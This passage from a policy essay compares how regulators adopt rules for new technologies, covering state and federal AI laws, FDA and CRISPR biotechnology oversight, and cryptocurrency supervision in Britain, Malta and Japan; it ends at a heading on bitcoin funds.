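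California's example affected the final form of New York's law. Hochul wrote in her approval memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her approval depended on amendments that brought the bill closer to California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

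SB 53 was not yet in force when Hochul set the condition, so she can't have chosen California's version because it had worked. It did give her existing text to use, which suited a complaint about vague drafting. Matching California may also have protected New York, because she approved the act shortly after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws, and a law unlike any other state's would have left New York more exposed. Hochul also thought the original obligations were too broad, so she may have wanted a milder law, and matching California was a respectable way to get one.

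New York copied only part of California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes some provisions as a "marked departure" from it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers, can write further rules. Large developers must register with the office, report critical incidents within 72 hours and file an assessment of catastrophic risks every quarter.

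A law like this should cause less fear that companies will leave, because it applies to large developers that operate in New York, wherever they are based. A company would have to stop serving New Yorkers to escape it. Gilardi and Wasserfallen warn that governments often exaggerate how much they compete with one another. Newsom had more to lose than most governors, since by his count 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

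Borrowing text from California helped New York write its law before it had the staff to enforce it. Hochul announced the new office's first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the law was due to take effect, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Department staff with expertise in AI and cybersecurity were already working on it, and more hires were due. But California's text can't help staff judge whether a company's account of its own catastrophic risks is believable, which they will soon have to do when they read the quarterly assessments.

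Illinois had more to copy, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that its law follows the California and New York bills. Pritzker presented it as part of a national framework that states were building because Congress would not act. The law's compulsory audits go further than either bill, and *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes them as a new standard for such laws. Neither California nor New York could show that audits work, so Illinois experimented with audits and relied on precedent for the rest of its law. Six months of California's law was too short a time to show whether the rest worked, but it was enough to show that companies could operate under it.

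Of the three states, California best supports the idea that new expertise led a government to act, though the milder bill is an equally good explanation. In New York the precedent clearly mattered, but mainly for its wording.

### Federal moves against state laws

Congress could override all of these state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that a June 2026 draft bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The bill would instead have required large developers to disclose catastrophic risks to the federal government. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

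After collecting feedback for seven weeks, the two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would override fewer state laws. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according to a press statement collected by Capitol Releases. Representative Scott Peters, who backs the bill, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to fifty different state laws, in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws but would go further, imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

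The FRONTIER Act's main duties are similar to those states had already enacted. California's law requires published frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois's requires yearly audits. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested in 2022 that California's AI rules might shape federal ones. The similarity doesn't prove that state laws influenced the Act, since state and federal lawmakers could both have drawn on companies' voluntary practices. But it resembles Callander and Harstad's tournament model, in which states have a reason to experiment because the central government may adopt the winning state's rule nationwide.

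A federal ban on state laws would discourage experiments if Congress did not replace those laws with something similar. The rule that was worth +1 to the leaders at 60% had an expected benefit of 2, minus 1 for enacting it. If they see a 50% chance that Congress will cancel the rule before it has any effect, the expected benefit halves to 1 and the net value falls to 0. The agency would then probably wait, however good its peers' evidence was. The threat of federal action did not stop Hochul or Pritzker, who both cited federal inaction as a reason for states to act. It may have held back other governors, but that is hard to measure.

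### The EU AI Act as model and warning

In 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that other governments would copy parts of it. They expected some to see it as a good blueprint, and others to follow because their companies already had to comply or because the EU promoted its approach through international bodies and trade rules. Pressure through trade rules isn't among the four things a peer provides, and Gilardi and Wasserfallen don't count outright coercion as diffusion, because a coerced government isn't really making its own choice.

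Siegmann and Anderljung also thought the blueprint would be less persuasive if other governments doubted the EU's expertise in AI. There was some reason for doubt, since the draft required the data used to train high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". That is close to impossible for a large data set, although the accompanying notes contained a more achievable version of the requirement. But the EU also had long experience with product safety testing, many officials with doctorates in economics or technical subjects, and expert groups on AI.

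In the worked example, leaders who start at 50% end up as confident as they think the peer is accurate, so a peer they think is right 60% of the time makes them 60% sure. They need to be more than 55% sure to act, so they will act on the EU's example only if they think it gets such questions right more than 55% of the time. An agency that thinks little of its own expertise but even less of the EU's will learn almost nothing from the EU's example. It could still copy the EU's text, though few officials want to copy a government they think doesn't understand the subject.

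Leaders with a low enough opinion of a peer will count its adoption of a rule as evidence against the rule. If they think that the EU adopts unnecessary rules more readily than necessary ones, and so is right only 40% of the time, its adoption of the rule lowers their estimate to 40% and the value to −3. American officials treated Europe as a warning before the AI Act existed. In 2020 the first Trump administration criticised the EU for its potentially strict rules on AI, and the administration's guidance told federal agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that would deny society the benefits of AI. The Commission had published only a white paper by then, so this reaction can't have come from evidence of how the EU's rules worked.

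The EU has since strengthened its critics' case by postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. A government that doubts its own expertise could reasonably conclude that such rules are hard to carry out even with 27 countries behind them. The delay also gives other governments less protection against losing companies, because firms that dislike a strict rule at home now face fewer requirements in Europe than they would have without the delay.

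The EU's hesitation shows the difficulty of going first, without any of the four benefits. The EU had no comparable law with results to study, no text to copy and nobody to share the blame, and its companies had rivals in countries with looser rules. If concern about competitiveness matters as much as the New York Times found, the EU will be more willing to tighten its rules when other large economies adopt similar ones, even if it learns nothing new about AI.

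Other governments may learn more from enforcement of the Act than from its text. If the Commission opens its expected case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and wins, regulators elsewhere will learn that a body with a small technical staff can enforce the law against a leading developer. If it loses, they will have to work out why, because a defeat on the exemption for testing would be a reason to draft their own law differently, while a defeat on the adequacy of OpenAI's risk assessment would be a reason to hire more engineers.

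## Biotechnology: when agencies claim a new technology and whom they follow

Biotechnology regulators have employed capable scientists for decades, so they are a useful test of the idea that agencies hold back because they doubt their own expertise. If confidence mattered most, an expert agency would claim authority over a new technology soon after its scientists understood it.

Maor (2010), in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, offers a different account of the FDA. He argues that a regulator is most likely to publicly claim legal authority over a novel technology when its reputation is at stake. This tends to happen when new information appears about how serious the technology's harm could be, or when a rival regulator either tries to formalize its own authority or fails to do so despite being officially required to. Maor traced how the FDA came to claim authority over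 gene therapy, complex laboratory tests, human tissue transplants and human cloning, and concluded that these histories support his account.

When an agency acts after news of harm, its response is ambiguous evidence that it cares about its reputation, because a report of deaths could convince even leaders unconcerned with reputation that a rule was necessary. A response to a rival agency's move is better evidence, because the move gives leaders little new information about the harm or about their own staff.

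The FDA had an obvious potential rival in regulating gene therapy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, also reviewed gene therapy trials. In October 1993 the FDA published a notice explaining that existing law already gave it authority over these trials, and invited comments. The two agencies' oversight overlapped for decades. Grens's *The NIH Loosens Grip on Gene Therapy Trials* reports that their heads proposed limiting the NIH's role only in 2018, because the FDA could handle the task alone. The FDA gained most of its experience with gene therapies after it claimed authority over them, so that experience can't explain the claim.

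### Human tissue

In the early 1990s, American surgeons used donated skin, bone and tendons in about 450,000 operations a year. *Statement by Kathryn C. Zoon* (2001) lists the incidents that led the FDA to rethink its approach to these materials. In one, discovered in 1991, seven people had caught HIV from the organs and tissue of a single donor who had tested negative. That July, a government work group recommended standards for screening donors and urged agencies to proceed with their regulations "as expeditiously as possible", but the FDA took nearly two and a half years to do so.

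On 15 October 1993, witnesses told a congressional hearing that dealers were offering tissue from abroad with little record of how the donors had died or whether anyone had tested them. Undercover FDA investigators found two brokers selling such tissue, and one blood sample tested positive for hepatitis B. In November, two members of Congress introduced a bill to regulate tissue banks. The FDA's emergency rule took effect on 14 December, 60 days after the hearing. The FDA's *Human Tissue Intended for Transplantation* (1997) acknowledges that the hearing sped up the move towards regulation.

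The agency's expertise can't have changed much in those 60 days. It already relied partly on the same disease-control law to protect the blood supply, and tests for HIV and hepatitis existed. Its confidence may explain how it wrote a rule so fast, but not why it had waited. Reputation explains the timing better, since Congress had just exposed a gap that the agency had been told to examine in a government report two years earlier. But the undercover findings, which came at the same moment, were also new evidence of danger, so we can't separate the effect of that evidence from the effect of reputation.

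The FDA did not follow other countries' example when it acted to regulate transplant tissue. Officials believed that no country had regulated it before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Acts to Ensure Safety of Transplant Tissue* (1993).

Enforcement was much less steady. According to Zoon's figures, the FDA inspected 41 tissue establishments in fiscal 1994 and four in 1996. A 1995 court order that temporarily stopped the agency from detaining one company's shipments may have contributed to the drop. Inspections later recovered to about 100 a year, but in January 2001 government auditors still found 36 tissue banks that the FDA had never visited.

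### Human cloning

In February 1997 the public learned that Scottish scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly. President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning in March, and his bioethics commission recommended in June that Congress ban it. The FDA did not claim authority over human cloning that year, although it published a general plan for regulating treatments made from cells and tissue.

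According to *Does the FDA Have Authority to Regulate Human Cloning?* (Price, 1998), Richard Seed, a physicist, announced in early January 1998 that he would clone a human being with private money. On 11 January the health secretary, Donna Shalala, called him a "mad scientist". Two days later the biotechnology industry's trade association wrote to her that the FDA could stop him under existing law. By 20 January newspapers were reporting that the FDA's acting commissioner agreed.

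Price thinks the industry was trying to avoid something worse, since two Senate bills would have banned the cloning technique itself, including its use in research on growing replacement organs.

The FDA's scientists presumably knew little more about human cloning that January than they had the previous spring. Nobody had any experience of it, and the FDA gave this ignorance as its reason for stepping in. In February it told Senator Edward Kennedy that it would not permit any attempt until researchers had addressed "major unresolved safety questions". The Federal Election Commission's chairman, by contrast, concluded from his agency's ignorance of AI that it should not step in.

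The two agencies' legal powers explain much of this contrast. Under American drug law, anyone who wants to test a new drug on people needs the FDA's permission first. By treating cloning as a drug trial, the FDA could forbid it without working out how to do it safely. It would have to judge the science only if somebody applied. An agency that has to write a rule before it can restrain anyone needs to know much more at the start.

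Price concluded that the FDA's legal claim appeared unsupportable. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Biotechnology and Public Policy* (2003) records the law professor Richard Merrill calling it "something of a stretch", though perhaps not an illegitimate one. He said that it began with the acting commissioner's answer on a radio call-in show, and that the FDA, which had published a formal notice for gene therapy, never published one for this claim. An agency calmly extending its expertise would probably have done so.

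Merrill also pointed out that the FDA had not tried to regulate other reproductive technologies as drugs, although they were in wide use. He suggested that it held back because none of them had FDA approval, so claiming authority over them would have immediately made fertility clinics' work unlawful. The FDA could learn far more about these treatments than about human cloning, but it claimed authority over cloning, which nobody was yet doing and few people would defend.

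### What became of the claim over laboratory tests

Many laboratories design tests that only they use. The FDA spent decades trying to extend its oversight to these tests. In May 2024 it adopted a rule that added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products. Industry groups sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. According to *The Future Of Lab-Test Regs After FDA Rescinds Rule* (Coen, Kelly and Rich, 2025), the court held that the FDA had no authority to regulate the tests as medical devices. The agency did not appeal, and that September it restored the old definition. The federal agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme still regulates the laboratories.

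The court objected to the FDA's authority, not its competence, but the agency's stated confidence in its own rule also fell. *Ten Words We Won't Miss* (Gonzalez, 2025), a post on a law firm's blog critical of the rule, notes that the FDA reused its main 2024 estimates of costs and benefits when it withdrew the rule. This time the agency stressed that the ranges overlapped, so the rule might have done net harm, and that the estimates left out effects on innovation that were hard to assess. The administration had changed in the meantime. An agency's description of its uncertainty can therefore change with its leaders even when its estimates stay the same.

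Maor's account covers when an agency announces a claim, but not whether the claim lasts. A threat to its reputation may push an agency to claim more than its statute allows.

### CRISPR in the United States and the European Union

CRISPR, a gene-editing method developed in 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen place, which makes precise changes much cheaper and easier. *Uncertainty, institutions and regulatory responses to emerging technologies* (Asquer and Krachkovskaya, 2020) compares how the US and the EU responded to it up to 2019. Officials on both sides had good scientific advice, but they were unsure how the technology would develop, how it would affect the organisations involved and what any given rule would do.

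In the United States, the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture have shared the review of biotechnology products since 1986, but they did not treat CRISPR alike. The Department of Agriculture regulated a plant if it contained genes from another organism, but not if CRISPR had only switched a gene off. The FDA reviewed a product even if it contained only a tiny piece of new genetic material. The agencies had the same science available, and their statutes probably explain much of the difference. The department's power over modified plants comes from a law against plant pests, and many edited plants involve no pest. By October 2020 it had issued more than 90 letters telling developers that it did not regulate their gene-edited plants, according to *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions* (Entine,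 Felipe and colleagues, 2021).

It was unclear whether the EU's strict 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) covered CRISPR. In February 2014, the European Parliament asked the Commission to clarify this. The national science academies' joint council advised in 2015 that the directive should not cover edited plants without foreign DNA. Germany's food safety office took a similar view, while its nature conservation agency thought the new techniques could pose environmental risks and should fall under the GMO rules.

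A dispute between a French farmers' union and the French government led France to ask the European Court of Justice to settle the matter, which neither the Commission nor the Parliament had done. In July 2018 the court ruled that the directive covered the new techniques. The Commission's chief scientific advisers called the ruling a setback for innovation.

Asquer and Krachkovskaya attribute the difference mainly to existing institutions. The US government reviewed its system with future products in mind and adjusted it. The EU did not change its law, so the old law applied by default. The German case supports their view that knowledge was not the only factor, since two agencies of one government assessed the same technique and disagreed about how much unproven risk to accept. Self-doubt, which the study did not measure, could still partly explain the Commission's years of inaction, but officials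 confident in their science also had reason to avoid a fight over genetically modified food.

The ruling left the EU with a rule it could not fully enforce. In April 2019 a policy department of the Parliament acknowledged that border controls could not identify CRISPR products. The court was deciding only what the directive meant, whereas a regulator drafting such a rule would have had to ask whether its inspectors could check compliance.

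The EU has since changed course. Under a law that entered into force in July 2026, plants with small changes that traditional breeding could have produced will be exempt from the GMO rules, according to MoFo's *Plant Gene-Editing Regulation Roundup*. The law will apply fully from July 2028, more than 14 years after the Parliament first asked for the change.

### The National Academies' advice

In 2017 the White House concluded that the American system still protected health and the environment, but that confusion about which agency was responsible made it inefficient. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, were less satisfied. Their report that year, *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology*, called for the three agencies to strengthen their scientific capabilities, tools and expertise, look further ahead for new products and make more use of pilot projects.

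There is little evidence on whether the agencies followed this advice. The clearest change went in another direction. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to exempt low-risk farm biotechnology from undue regulation, and the Department of Agriculture issued a new rule the next year. The rule exempts some single edits that conventional breeding could have made, and it no longer requires a separate review of every new plant. Once the department has cleared a crop in which a gene works through a particular biochemical process, other versions of that crop that use the same process need no further review. Entine and colleagues present this as a result of long experience, which is plausible. It also narrows the perceived expertise gap by reducing what the department needs to know, whereas the National Academies wanted agencies to know more.

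In April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, recommended preparing regulatory agencies for novel products, a point similar to one in the 2017 report. The commission has since been working out what Congress could do to achieve that (NSCEB, *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, 2026). Much of the 2017 advice had probably not been carried out, although new products may also have created new gaps.

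### How Argentina's rule on gene-edited crops spread

Argentina's regulators took up the new breeding techniques before the country had a crisis or a court case. Argentina has had a biotechnology commission since 1991 and was among the first countries to grow modified crops commercially, in 1996. In 2012 its regulators noticed how often scientific papers mentioned the new techniques, and they read an influential report on them by the European Commission's research centre. They worked through published examples, asked whether each counted as a GMO and concluded that many did not.

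In 2015 Argentina became the first country to adopt a procedure for deciding case by case whether a plant counts as genetically modified. A developer consults the regulators, who check whether the plant contains a "novel combination of genetic material". That phrase comes from the Cartagena Protocol, an international treaty on modified organisms. If the plant has no such combination, it counts as an ordinary new variety. Regulators will also give an early opinion on a plant that exists only as a design.

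Argentina's regulators seem to have acted out of technical self-confidence. They had experience, expected a new kind of product, and prepared for it using European science that the EU had not yet turned into policy. But Argentina is also one of the world's largest growers of modified crops, so it had a commercial reason to hurry. The case doesn't contradict Maor either, since his account is about agencies that claim authority over new technologies, and Argentina's procedure mostly identified plants that did not need to be regulated as GMOs.

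Several countries in the region then adopted similar rules.

| Date | Country | Link to Argentina's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 or 2017 | Chile | The text strongly resembles Argentina's |
| January 2018 | Brazil | A different text that leads to the same conclusions |
| 2018 | Colombia | The text strongly resembles Argentina's |
| 2019 | Paraguay, Ecuador, Guatemala and Honduras | Less detailed rules that point the same way |
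| June 2026 | Panama | The same kind of prior consultation, citing other countries in the region |

Chile's date depends on the source: Entine and colleagues give 2016, and *Genome Edited Crops Touch the Market* gives 2017.

The wording is the best evidence of borrowing, and it is strong for Chile and Colombia. Regulators also had opportunities to exchange ideas. IICA's *Argentina presents the International Statement on Agricultural Applications of Precision Biotechnology* (2018) describes a meeting of regulators and scientists in Cali, Colombia, that led to a statement on gene editing. Argentina presented the statement at the World Trade Organization with other countries' support. Lema (2019), in *Regulatory aspects of gene editing in Argentina*, writes that other countries considered the Argentine rule when developing their own. He worked for the ministry responsible for the rule, so he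 had some interest in its reputation as a model.

Lema also co-wrote the paper by Entine and colleagues, which is more cautious about why the neighbours acted. It suggests that they had purely domestic reasons, since they had mature regulatory systems and wanted predictable rules for local projects. Both accounts can be true, because a government can decide for itself that it needs a rule and then borrow the text, much as New York did with California's.

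Brazil's decision is better independent evidence that the approach makes sense. Its biosafety commission set up an expert group in 2014, before Argentina had finished its rule, and the group studied the techniques for three years. All 27 commission members voted for the result. However, Brazil also drew on other countries' experience.

Economic competition probably helped the approach spread. Plant breeders and regulatory experts in one survey estimated that bringing an edited crop to market takes 14 years and $24.5 million if it is regulated as a GMO, but 5 years and $10.5 million if it is treated as an ordinary variety. A country that keeps the strict treatment while its neighbours drop it may lose breeders to them. Other countries' example can make a government more willing to regulate, but here it gave governments a reason to relax strict rules.

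### Relying on another regulator's assessment

Some regulators use other regulators' findings as well as their rules. Medicines regulators call it reliance when one regulator draws on another's assessment of a product in making its own decision. This can save a small agency much of the work of testing or reviewing each product.

Panama's 2026 resolution on gene editing allows its biosafety commission to recognise a finding by a trading partner's authorities that an edited organism is not a modified organism under the Cartagena Protocol (Gaceta Oficial, 2026). The commission must first validate the technical information and consider the case individually. When the science leaves its members unsure, they are to apply criteria agreed with countries that have equivalent regulatory systems.

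Panama therefore still needs scientists who can read a foreign assessment, though fewer than it would need to produce one. The shortcut applies when a foreign regulator has cleared a plant, but not when it has found that the plant is a GMO. If the foreign regulator wrongly clears a plant, Panama may repeat the mistake unless its own check catches it. This design fits the resolution's stated worry that unclear procedures discourage research. A commission that doubted its own expertise and mainly feared missing a danger would have accepted foreign findings that a plant is a GMO and checked the clearances itself.

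### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The FDA had much the same expertise just before and just after it claimed authority over tissue and cloning, so growing confidence is a poor explanation for when it acted. Confidence may still matter for AI regulators. Every agency here already had considerable expertise, so comparing them could hide the effect of having little. An agency with no engineers may hold back where the FDA would not.

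Maor's cases also all ended with an agency claiming the technology. To find out what makes agencies do this, researchers would need to compare these cases with technologies that the same agency left alone, such as fertility treatments. For AI, the agencies that never made a claim most need explaining.

The FDA's approval powers let it claim authority over cloning while knowing little about it. Few AI regulators have similar powers, so a lack of expertise is likely to hold most of them back more than it did the FDA.

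Argentina's neighbours could easily borrow its rule because they shared a treaty definition of a modified organism. AI laws use different thresholds, such as training computation in the EU and company revenue in Illinois. Relying on another country's assessment would also be harder for AI, because a company can update a chatbot a week after it is assessed, whereas a seed variety stays much the same. A small country that relied on a foreign test of an AI model would have to know whether the model on sale was still the one tested.

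## Cryptocurrency: self-regulation, reputation and political reversal

The biotechnology agencies had capable scientists when gene therapy and cloning arrived, but financial regulators had little experience of anything like cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin, which dates from 2008, is a digital asset that people can send to one another without a bank, because a network of computers keeps the record of who owns what. Some people use it for payments and others buy it as an investment, and for years it was unclear whether the law should treat it as money or as a financial product, and therefore who should regulate it. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investments such as shares, and states license companies that transfer money. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) supervise the exchanges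 where people buy and sell crypto. In the EU, national authorities license crypto companies under a single EU law, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates those authorities.

### What three regulators said in public

In *Keeping up with cryptocurrencies*, Fahy, Douglas and van Erp (2021) compared how the FCA, New York State's Department of Financial Services and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) wrote about crypto. They searched the agencies' websites and Twitter accounts for texts published before March 2018 and found 538, from tweets to speeches. They coded a random sample of 351 for what each agency said about its own performance, ethics, adherence to procedure and technical expertise. They then compared the results with how each agency had presented itself in the three years before it first mentioned crypto.

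All three agencies sought publicity. Tweets were the most common kind of text, at 35% of ASIC's output, 46% of the FCA's and 57% of New York's. Each agency presented its work on crypto as a natural extension of its existing work, with some additions.

| Regulator | Image before crypto | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Tough on Wall Street and willing to act without other regulators | The country's first special licence for crypto companies, and help for innovation |
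| FCA | Flexible, proactive and a world leader | Direct help for new businesses, including the world's first regulatory sandbox |
| ASIC | Careful about procedure and good at cooperating | A "world-first" exemption that let new companies test products without a full licence |

Maor, whose account of the FDA came up earlier, thinks agencies prefer to put off claiming jurisdiction over a risky new technology until a threat to their reputation forces them to act. Fahy and colleagues found that some agencies seemed to see crypto as an opportunity. New York's department and the FCA had both replaced regulators that people blamed for the 2008 financial crisis, and crypto gave them a chance to show they were better. Technology companies were also much more popular than banks at the time. New York also wanted to protect its territory, because a federal bank regulator was considering national charters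 for technology companies. New York sued to stop it.

Fahy and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agencies got involved because they expected to succeed. Crypto users were anonymous, trades crossed borders and the law was unclear, so regulating crypto was likely to go badly. But that doesn't show that the regulators knew it would. An overconfident agency would have got involved too, and the study did not include interviews that might have revealed what officials privately expected.

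None of the three agencies emphasized its technical expertise, and New York mentioned once or twice that it lacked expertise on cryptocurrencies. Fahy and colleagues suggest that the agencies may have wanted to keep expectations low. They also note that their coding captured only explicit statements, and that an agency is more likely to demonstrate technical competence than to claim it. Either way, the agencies mostly advertised their energy and originality. Similarly, a regulator that launches a "world-first" scheme for AI tells the public very little about whether its staff can judge an AI model.

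An agency's public confidence is weak evidence of its expertise if nearly every agency sounds confident. Suppose that half of all agencies understand a new technology well, and that 90% of those agencies and 80% of the rest sound confident in public. Hearing an agency sound confident then raises the chance that it understands the technology from 50% to only 53%, while hearing it express doubt lowers the chance to 33%.

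The study covers only three regulators, all in rich English-speaking places. Its sample also leaves out what the agencies wrote about other subjects after crypto appeared, so they may have been changing how they presented themselves in general, not just on crypto.

### Britain's shortage of crypto specialists

The FCA had to use its expertise in January 2020, when it began registering crypto companies under money laundering rules. *Financial services regulation* (2023), a report by the National Audit Office (NAO), which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, describes what happened. Companies that were already trading had until 10 January 2021 to register. The FCA received more applications than it expected and didn't have enough skilled staff to process them in time. It moved people from other work, but they needed training and support. It therefore let companies with pending applications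 keep trading under a temporary regime until July 2021, and later extended the regime to the end of March 2022.

The shortage slowed the FCA but did not make it lenient. It assessed 158 applications between 2020 and 2021 and registered 29 companies, or 18%. The rest withdrew, or the FCA rejected them. But the delay left the FCA with less information about companies in the temporary regime while they went on serving customers.

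The FCA had been promoting itself as a leader in financial innovation for years before this, with some justification. By the end of 2022 its sandbox had supported 867 companies, and the NAO judged its tools for regulating innovation to be well developed. But supervising small trials by companies that want help is different from checking whether a crypto exchange would detect a drug dealer among its customers. The FCA seems to have discovered how short of staff it was for these checks only when the applications arrived.

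Enforcement was slow too. The FCA had power over operators of crypto ATMs, machines that turn cash into crypto, from January 2020. It warned them in March 2022 that they needed to be registered, and began enforcement against illegal ATMs in February 2023, when it gathered evidence from suspected sites with the police. The NAO uses this case to illustrate how long enforcement can take even when a regulator has the power to act, and doesn't blame the three-year delay on a lack of crypto skills. Finding an unregistered machine in a corner shop presumably requires investigators more than experts in cryptography. The FCA also tried milder measures before then, and reported ATM activity fell by 68% in 2022, though the FCA's work doesn't account for all of that fall.

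The FCA lacked legal authority over much of the rest of the crypto market. The Treasury consulted in July 2020 on bringing crypto advertising under the FCA's rules, but the law didn't change until June 2023, a delay that more specialists at the FCA would not have shortened. The change took effect that October, and the FCA gave some companies until January 2024 to build the systems the rules required, such as personalised risk warnings.

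The FCA was hiring quickly by then. Its authorisations division, which decides on applications, grew by 67% between August 2020 and August 2023. But people with the right skills were hard to recruit and keep because other employers wanted them too, and the share of all FCA staff with less than two years' service rose from 22% to 37% in the last year of that period. In February 2025, five years after the FCA gained its powers, a court jailed an operator of illegal crypto ATMs for four years, the first sentence of its kind in Britain. A much wider licensing regime for crypto companies is due to start in October 2027, so the FCA may face another rush of applications.

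### Malta's quick licences

Malta had the specialists the FCA was short of, but its handling of a licence still drew criticism from other European regulators. Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), a crypto company licensed in one member state can serve customers in all of them, so a careless authority in one country can harm people in the others. Malta granted its first licences on 27 January 2025, a few weeks after the rules took effect, according to CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*. The article also cites a June 2025 Reuters report in which a senior regulatory official asked how one of the EU's smallest countries could approve so many companies so quickly.

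ESMA decided in April 2025 to review how the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had licensed one company, which it did not name. BusinessNow.mt reports the ratings that the reviewers gave in July:

| What the reviewers assessed | How far Malta met expectations |
| --- | --- |
| Supervisory settings and resources | Fully |
| Supervision and use of powers | Largely |
| Decision to license the company | Partially |

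The reviewers praised Malta for recruiting crypto specialists, and Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* describes how Malta worked with local universities to find them. But Malta approved the company without resolving significant problems with its business plan, conflicts of interest, governance, computer systems and controls on money laundering. A regulator has the most leverage just before it grants a licence. Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation* reports that the reviewers found it "unclear" why Malta hadn't used that leverage to get the main deficiencies fixed.

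The MFSA (2025) responded by claiming "proven expertise, as confirmed in the ESMA Peer Review Report". Its statement mentions good practices and opportunities to improve but leaves out the "partially" rating. Christopher Buttigieg, its head of supervision, told BusinessNow.mt that "we know the subject and our companies", and then gave all three ratings, including "partially".

This is a rare case in which outside reviewers checked a regulator's opinion of its own expertise. The MFSA and the reviewers agreed about its knowledge and staffing, so its confidence was reasonable. However, in one decision it made a mistake that expert staff should have been able to avoid.

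Confidence may have contributed to the mistake. The MFSA had supervised crypto companies for seven years, and it says it used that experience to build efficiency into its licensing. Officials who feel they know a company may be too quick to accept its promise to fix something later. But Malta also had an economic reason to be quick. In 2017 its government decided it wanted this technology to become another pillar of the economy, and the MFSA's chief executive said he hoped the review would reassure companies considering a Maltese licence. The authority had not always granted licences readily. More than 180 crypto companies had registered in Malta, but only 13 got a licence through its earlier process.

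The reviewers also had some stake in the outcome. They came from ESMA, the European Banking Authority and national authorities, and ESMA would gain power if governments decided that national authorities could not be trusted with large crypto companies. In September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian regulators asked for ESMA to supervise the most significant of these companies, citing major differences in how national authorities supervised the market, according to Harneys' *European authorities advocate for a stronger MiCA framework* (2025). Hiring specialists in countries with weaker supervision might not satisfy them, because Malta already had specialists.

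### Japan's industry body

Japan is the clearest case of officials admitting that they thought someone else knew more. In 2017 it became the first country to regulate crypto exchanges, requiring them to register with the Financial Services Agency (FSA). In January 2018 thieves took about $530 million from the exchange Coincheck, and in March the industry set up the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association. In September thieves took about $60 million from another company, which the FSA had already ordered twice to improve. On 24 October 2018 the FSA recognised the association as a self-regulatory body that could write rules for exchanges, police them and punish violations.

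A senior FSA official, who declined to be named, said that the industry moved very fast and that it was "better for experts to make rules" than for bureaucrats, according to a Reuters story carried by Asian Legal Business. Both reasons concern writing rules, and the FSA does not seem to have doubted that it could vet exchanges. It had approved no new exchanges since the previous December, although about 160 companies had expressed interest, and the official said that it was looking into more details than before. Some FSA officials wanted to regulate the industry more heavily.

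The FSA's doubts about its own expertise may not be the main reason for the arrangement. Japan already had similar bodies for other industries, such as securities brokers, so the FSA was using a familiar method. After two large thefts, the agency may also have wanted to share responsibility for any future ones.

The association's first rules took effect on the day it was recognized, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Financial Services Agency Accredits the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association* (2018). Its 100-page draft had proposed banning insider trading, keeping coins designed to hide their users' transactions off licensed exchanges, and capping bets made with borrowed money at four times the customer's deposit, according to Coinspeaker's *Cryptocurrency Industry Gains Self-regulatory Status in Japan*. Yuri Suzuki, a lawyer who follows the industry, thought the association's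 rules were stricter than the law but doubted that the association could hire enough people who understood crypto exchanges. If she was right, the FSA, which was short of experts, was relying on a body that would also struggle to find them.

Within four years the FSA was publicly unhappy with the association. CoinDesk (2022) reports that a Financial Times investigation, based partly on leaked minutes, found that the FSA had given the association an "extremely stern warning". The same year, the association conditionally approved a token issued by the exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, and Forkast reports that a lawmaker who had helped write Japan's crypto policy complained that the association had not warned investors about the token's risks.

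Japan has since moved much of this regulation into law. In February, the Financial Services Agency (2026) set out a plan to put bans on certain conduct into laws and regulations instead of the association's rules. The agency would keep the association but says the association's organisation needs "substantial enhancement". On 15 July, parliament passed a bill that regulates crypto under the same law as shares and raises the maximum prison sentence for unregistered traders from three years to ten, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Enacts Bill to Boost Crypto Assets Regulation* (2026).

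This roughly fits an agency that delegated because it knew too little and took the work back once it had learned more. But the reported reason for the new law was that more people were buying crypto as an investment, and the association's record would have been a good reason to change course even if the FSA had learned nothing. By 2026 the agency was doubting the industry's abilities rather than its own. In April the Financial Services Agency (2026) wrote that individual crypto companies might not be able to deal with recent cyber risks on their own, and called for government and business to work together.

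### Bitcoin funds in Canada and the United States

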